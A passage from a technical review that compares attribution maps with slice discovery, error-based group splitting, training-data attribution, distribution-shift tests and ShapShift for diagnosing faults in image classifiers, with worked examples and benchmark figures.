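| Pictures | Share of pictures | Error rate | Share of errors |
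|---|---|---|---|
| Purses, weak "buckle" feature | 47% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Purses, strong "buckle" feature | 53% | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| Classified as Rhodesian ridgeback (a dog breed), weak "collar" feature | 30% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
| Classified as Rhodesian ridgeback, strong "collar" feature | 70% | 16.3% | 54.4% |

The 21-point gap for purses is far too large to be chance, even though Barlow picks the best of about 2,000 features and so would find some difference by chance alone. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, which makes the gap around eight standard errors.

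The gap may have causes other than the missing buckle. Purses without a visible buckle may also be soft cloth bags or lie further from the camera, and either could make them harder to classify. Singla and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. They did not test the effect of buckles by editing them in or out of pictures, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the copyright tag. They also analysed pictures that the classifier had trained on, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class. The classifier's errors on new pictures could follow a different pattern.

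Barlow's heatmaps show where one feature of the robust network is active, so they aren't attribution maps of the classifier's output. They help people name a cluster after the tree has found it. In a survey of 312 crowd workers, 43% of answers rated the heatmaps the most useful aid, and another 32% rated them equal to pictures that exaggerate the feature. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then examined two classes each. All could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. These results are more encouraging than those from studies in which people had to judge networks from attribution maps, but the practitioners had an easier task because they could see each cluster's error rate and the study didn't check their answers against a planted fault.

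The toy horse detector shows how the two approaches complement each other. All its test errors are untagged horses, whose maps look fine. Slice discovery should find these horses at once, because their error rate is 100%, compared with 20% for all horses. But if every horse in the test set carried the tag, the detector would make no errors for slice discovery to search, while the map of any horse would still attribute 60% of the score to the tag. Attribution is therefore most useful for finding faults that have not caused errors yet. The padding on aeroplane pictures, which SpRAy found, was close to such a fault, because it mostly helped the network classify aeroplanes correctly.

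### Splitting each class into easy and hard pictures

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) use the errors even more directly in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. They train a network, then divide each class into the pictures it got right (the easy group) and the pictures it got wrong (the hard group). They then train a separate output for each group and can repeat the split. For a new picture, the highest output gives both a class and a group.

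Their reasoning uses Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Let $\rho$ be the share of pictures with the usual background, and suppose the network follows the background in all but a share $\epsilon$ of cases. By Bayes' rule, the share of unusual combinations among the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

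With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is $0.049/(0.019 + 0.049) \approx 72\%$, compared with 5% in the whole dataset.

Garg and colleagues knew the true groups in five datasets, so they could measure how much of each rare group ended up among the hard pictures of its class:

| Dataset | Rare group | Share sent to the hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 74% |
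| CelebA, hair colour | Blond men | 73% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 47% |
| UMNIST, digits | Eights, which are rare in training | 71% |
| CMNIST, coloured digits | Digits in another class's colour | 84% |

The hard group can also contain common pictures, and these rates don't show how many. The Waterbirds training set has 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land. About 8% of landbirds on land were not placed in the easy group. If the same rates held in training and all of those pictures went into the hard group, it would contain 151 landbirds on water and 269 on land, so the rare pictures would make up 36% of the group. The same calculation puts blond men at only 15% of the hard blond pictures. Garg and colleagues warn that common pictures can outnumber the rare ones. Still, blond men are only 6% of all blond people in the training set, so a reviewer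 who starts with the hard group will find them sooner.

Garg and colleagues formed these groups without attribution, then used Grad-CAM on five random pictures per group to describe what the classifier relied on in each. The maps highlighted the water and scenery for easy waterbirds, the bird itself for hard ones, and a coloured ring around the lesion for easy benign lesions. The maps thus suggested a cue for each group, though the pictures alone might have done so too. They did not apply Grad-CAM to the two datasets of digits, because digit identity and colour are global properties with no region for a map to highlight, but sorting by errors worked well on both datasets.

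This approach fails when there are no errors to sort by. Most of the networks Delzer and Bender trained had memorised their training pictures, so the first split would have left the hard groups empty. Mislabelled pictures are another problem, because they tend to end up in the hard group whatever they show. The approach also produces a new classifier, so its maps don't describe the one a developer already has.

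### Attribution and its rivals on the same fault

Published head-to-head tests are hard to find, and most don't measure diagnosis. The most informative figures come from Garg and colleagues, who compare their method with GEORGE, which clusters a network's internal features, and ExMap, which clusters the network's attribution heatmaps. All three methods use the groups they find to retrain a network. The table shows each retrained network's accuracy, in percent, on the true group it classifies least accurately.

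| Method | How it finds groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | UMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 63.3 | 40.3 | 93.9 |
| GEORGE | Clusters features | 76.2 | 53.7 | 95.7 |
| ExMap | Clusters heatmaps | 92.5 | 84.4 | 96.7 |
| Garg and colleagues | Sorts by errors | 88.0 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

Clustering heatmaps beat clustering features by 16 points on Waterbirds and 31 on CelebA. This is the best evidence that attribution helps, and it is much more favourable than Delzer and Bender's results with SpRAy. One reason may be that the rare groups in these datasets are larger, with 56 to 1,387 training pictures instead of 8.

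But the GEORGE and ExMap figures for these two datasets come from earlier papers, whose training details may differ. ExMap scored higher on Waterbirds than the 90.7% Group DRO reached with the true group labels, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Accuracy after retraining also depends on the repair method, not just the groups.

ExMap's lead on UMNIST is smaller but more surprising, because this is one of the datasets where Garg and colleagues consider heatmaps uninformative. An eight has a different shape from other digits, so its heatmap differs too, even if a viewer can't interpret the difference. Clustering heatmaps can therefore sometimes detect a cue that has no specific location, even though such cues are a problem for people reading the maps.

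Yan, Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by looking at the groups themselves. Their tool, which *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces, clusters a detector's errors by general-purpose image features and has language models describe each cluster. The rival was *AttributionScanner* (2024), which uses Grad-CAM to weight a network's features before clustering them. On the Waterbirds task, AttributionScanner produced seven problem groups and VISLIX five. Yan and colleagues report that AttributionScanner's groups centred on misleading backgrounds, while theirs also covered bird species and labelling problems. This fits what each method has to work with, but the comparison had no score for accuracy. (Several of the people behind VISLIX had also worked on AttributionScanner.)

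VISLIX also shows how slice discovery can exaggerate a fault, because it searches the errors first and then adds correct detections that look similar to them. When one expert searched a car detector's errors for snow, the resulting group had 5 false detections, 8 missed cars and a recall of 0.27, which implies only 3 correct detections. The group would have left out correctly detected cars in snow that looked a little different from the errors, so the true recall in snow could be much higher. Testing the detector on a labelled sample of snowy pictures would measure that recall directly.

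Other recent methods lower the requirements for slice discovery. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities to find words that describe its failures, and reaches 88.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group after retraining. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how well it recovers the known error groups in Waterbirds and CelebA, which is closer to diagnosis than measuring accuracy after retraining, and it consistently beats its baselines. However, it works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the class from them.

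A better test would plant several kinds of fault and run both approaches on each. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) has a suitable design, with three chest X-ray classifiers: one with medical devices as a spurious cue, one with too few side views of enlarged hearts, and one for which 30% of the positive labels on frontal views were wrong. It compared kinds of embeddings, but SpRAy could be run on the same three classifiers. Someone would still have to judge its clusters, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out.

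### Tracing an error to the training pictures

Training-data attribution assigns credit for a prediction to training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions, a common version, estimate how the loss on a test picture $t$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to a picture $z$:

$$I(z, t) = -\nabla_\theta L(t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of a picture's loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means $z$ makes the error on $t$ worse. The method requires the training pictures, their labels and the weights. It also takes a lot of computation, because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its $H$ has over 600 trillion entries, and practical versions of the method approximate it.

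*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares its own method, which highlights the influential pixels in training pictures, with Grad-CAM, an attribution map. A classifier of sheep and cows had learned to rely on a planted patch, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show the patch in pictures of these sheep because it wasn't there. The study's method did show the patch in training pictures, and gave it more importance the more the classifier relied on it.

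The comparison puts Grad-CAM at a slight disadvantage, because it was applied only to the misclassified sheep. Grad-CAM maps of the training pictures with the patch might have revealed it too, just as the toy detector's tag shows up in maps of tagged horses. Training-data attribution has the advantage of identifying which training pictures to inspect for a given error. People may still not recognise the fault in those pictures, as the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues showed.

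Listing the training pictures that affected a prediction should help find wrong labels, which attribution maps barely show, because this method uses the label of every training picture. It is less useful for finding a missing subgroup. If the training data contain no foals, for example, it can only list other pictures that affected the prediction.

### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data plausibly come from the same source. For a table, one can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column. For images, it makes more sense to compare embeddings. The maximum mean discrepancy does this with a similarity score $k$, such as the Gaussian kernel:

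$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old}, \text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new}, \text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old}, \text{new})},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs. If pictures within each batch have an average similarity of 0.6, and so do pictures from different batches, the result is 0. If the similarity between batches is only 0.4, the result is 0.4. Shuffling the pictures between the batches many times shows how large a value chance would produce. A third option is to compare the classifier's outputs, such as the share of pictures it assigns to each class.

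None of these tests needs labels, and the tests on inputs don't need the classifier either. But they can miss a small new subgroup. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level detects a shift only if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is at least about 0.061. A new subgroup that makes up 5% of the new rows adds at most about 0.05 to that gap, even if its values lie entirely outside the old range. If the data recorded subgroup membership, the counts would clearly show the new subgroup, with 50 members in the new rows and none in the old.

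Mougan Navarro's experiment with an unseen ethnic group comes closest to comparing these tests directly with attribution, and the input test did at least as well as attribution. Attribution had a clearer advantage in showing which changes the model used.

A significant result also doesn't show what has changed. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) presents methods for finding out. One compares how many examples in each dataset resemble a typical case, or prototype. If 10 of 1,000 training photographs but 150 of 1,000 new ones resemble a picture of a foal, the developer has found a data gap and knows what to collect. Another finds the examples whose removal would make feature importance most similar across the two datasets. Babbar and colleagues designed the prototypes to work on images and medical signals as well as tables.

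### Explaining a change in the average prediction

Suppose a bank's model approves more loans than last year, and the bank wants to know why. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the change among subgroups of applicants, instead of dividing one prediction among its features.

A small decision tree shows the calculation. It gives employed applicants with a high income a 90% chance of approval, other employed applicants 50%, and unemployed applicants 10%. Last year, 60% of applicants were employed, and half of those had a high income. This year, 80% are employed, but only a quarter of those have a high income. The average chance of approval rises from 46% to 50%.

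If only employment had changed, the rate would have risen by 12 points, from 46% to 58%. If incomes had already changed, the rise in employment would have added 10 points, from 40% to 50%. The Shapley value for employment is the average of these two effects, +11 points. The same calculation for income among employed people gives −7 points. The overall rise of 4 points is the sum of these two larger, opposite effects.

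For a forest, Bewley and colleagues apply this to the single tree that best accounts for the whole forest's change and report the rest as unexplained. For a neural network, they first fit a tree that imitates it. In tests on 250 shifts between American states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged below 6% for every type of model. But the imitation tree has to suit this purpose. On a diabetes dataset, a tree grown in the usual way left 73% of the change unexplained, while one grown to keep the unexplained part small left 8.1%.

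A small unexplained part doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right, because the unexplained part is a net figure. If predictions rise by 10 points in one branch for reasons the tree doesn't capture and fall by 10 points in an equally large branch, the two changes can cancel out. ShapShift also doesn't use correct answers, so it can't show whether the new approvals are mistakes. Bewley and colleagues compared it with two adapted methods that match old rows to new ones, but not with explanation shift, so it is unclear whether ShapShift or explanation shift would serve a bank better.

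### Choosing a test for each fault

The table lists the cheapest test that is likely to be adequate for each fault and what attribution could add to it.

| Fault | Cheapest adequate test | What attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| A known subgroup does badly | Accuracy on about 60 labelled pictures | A possible cause |
| An unknown subgroup causes many errors | Slice discovery, then a labelled sample | Clues to what the subgroup has in common |
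| A spurious cue that someone suspects | Add or remove the cue and compare the answers | Little |
| A spurious cue that nobody suspects and that has caused no errors | No cheap test without outside data | Candidate cues to test by editing, if they have a location or form clusters |
| A subgroup missing from the training data | Count labels, or compare both datasets with prototypes | Sometimes the unfamiliar region, through the model's uncertainty |
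| Wrong training labels | Recheck the pictures that the model gets wrong, or use training-data attribution | Little |
| Covariate shift | Two-sample test on inputs or embeddings | Which changes the model uses |
| Concept shift | Accuracy on newly labelled data | Nothing, if the inputs and the model stay the same |
| A change in the average prediction | Subgroup frequencies before and after, or ShapShift | Which columns' contributions moved |
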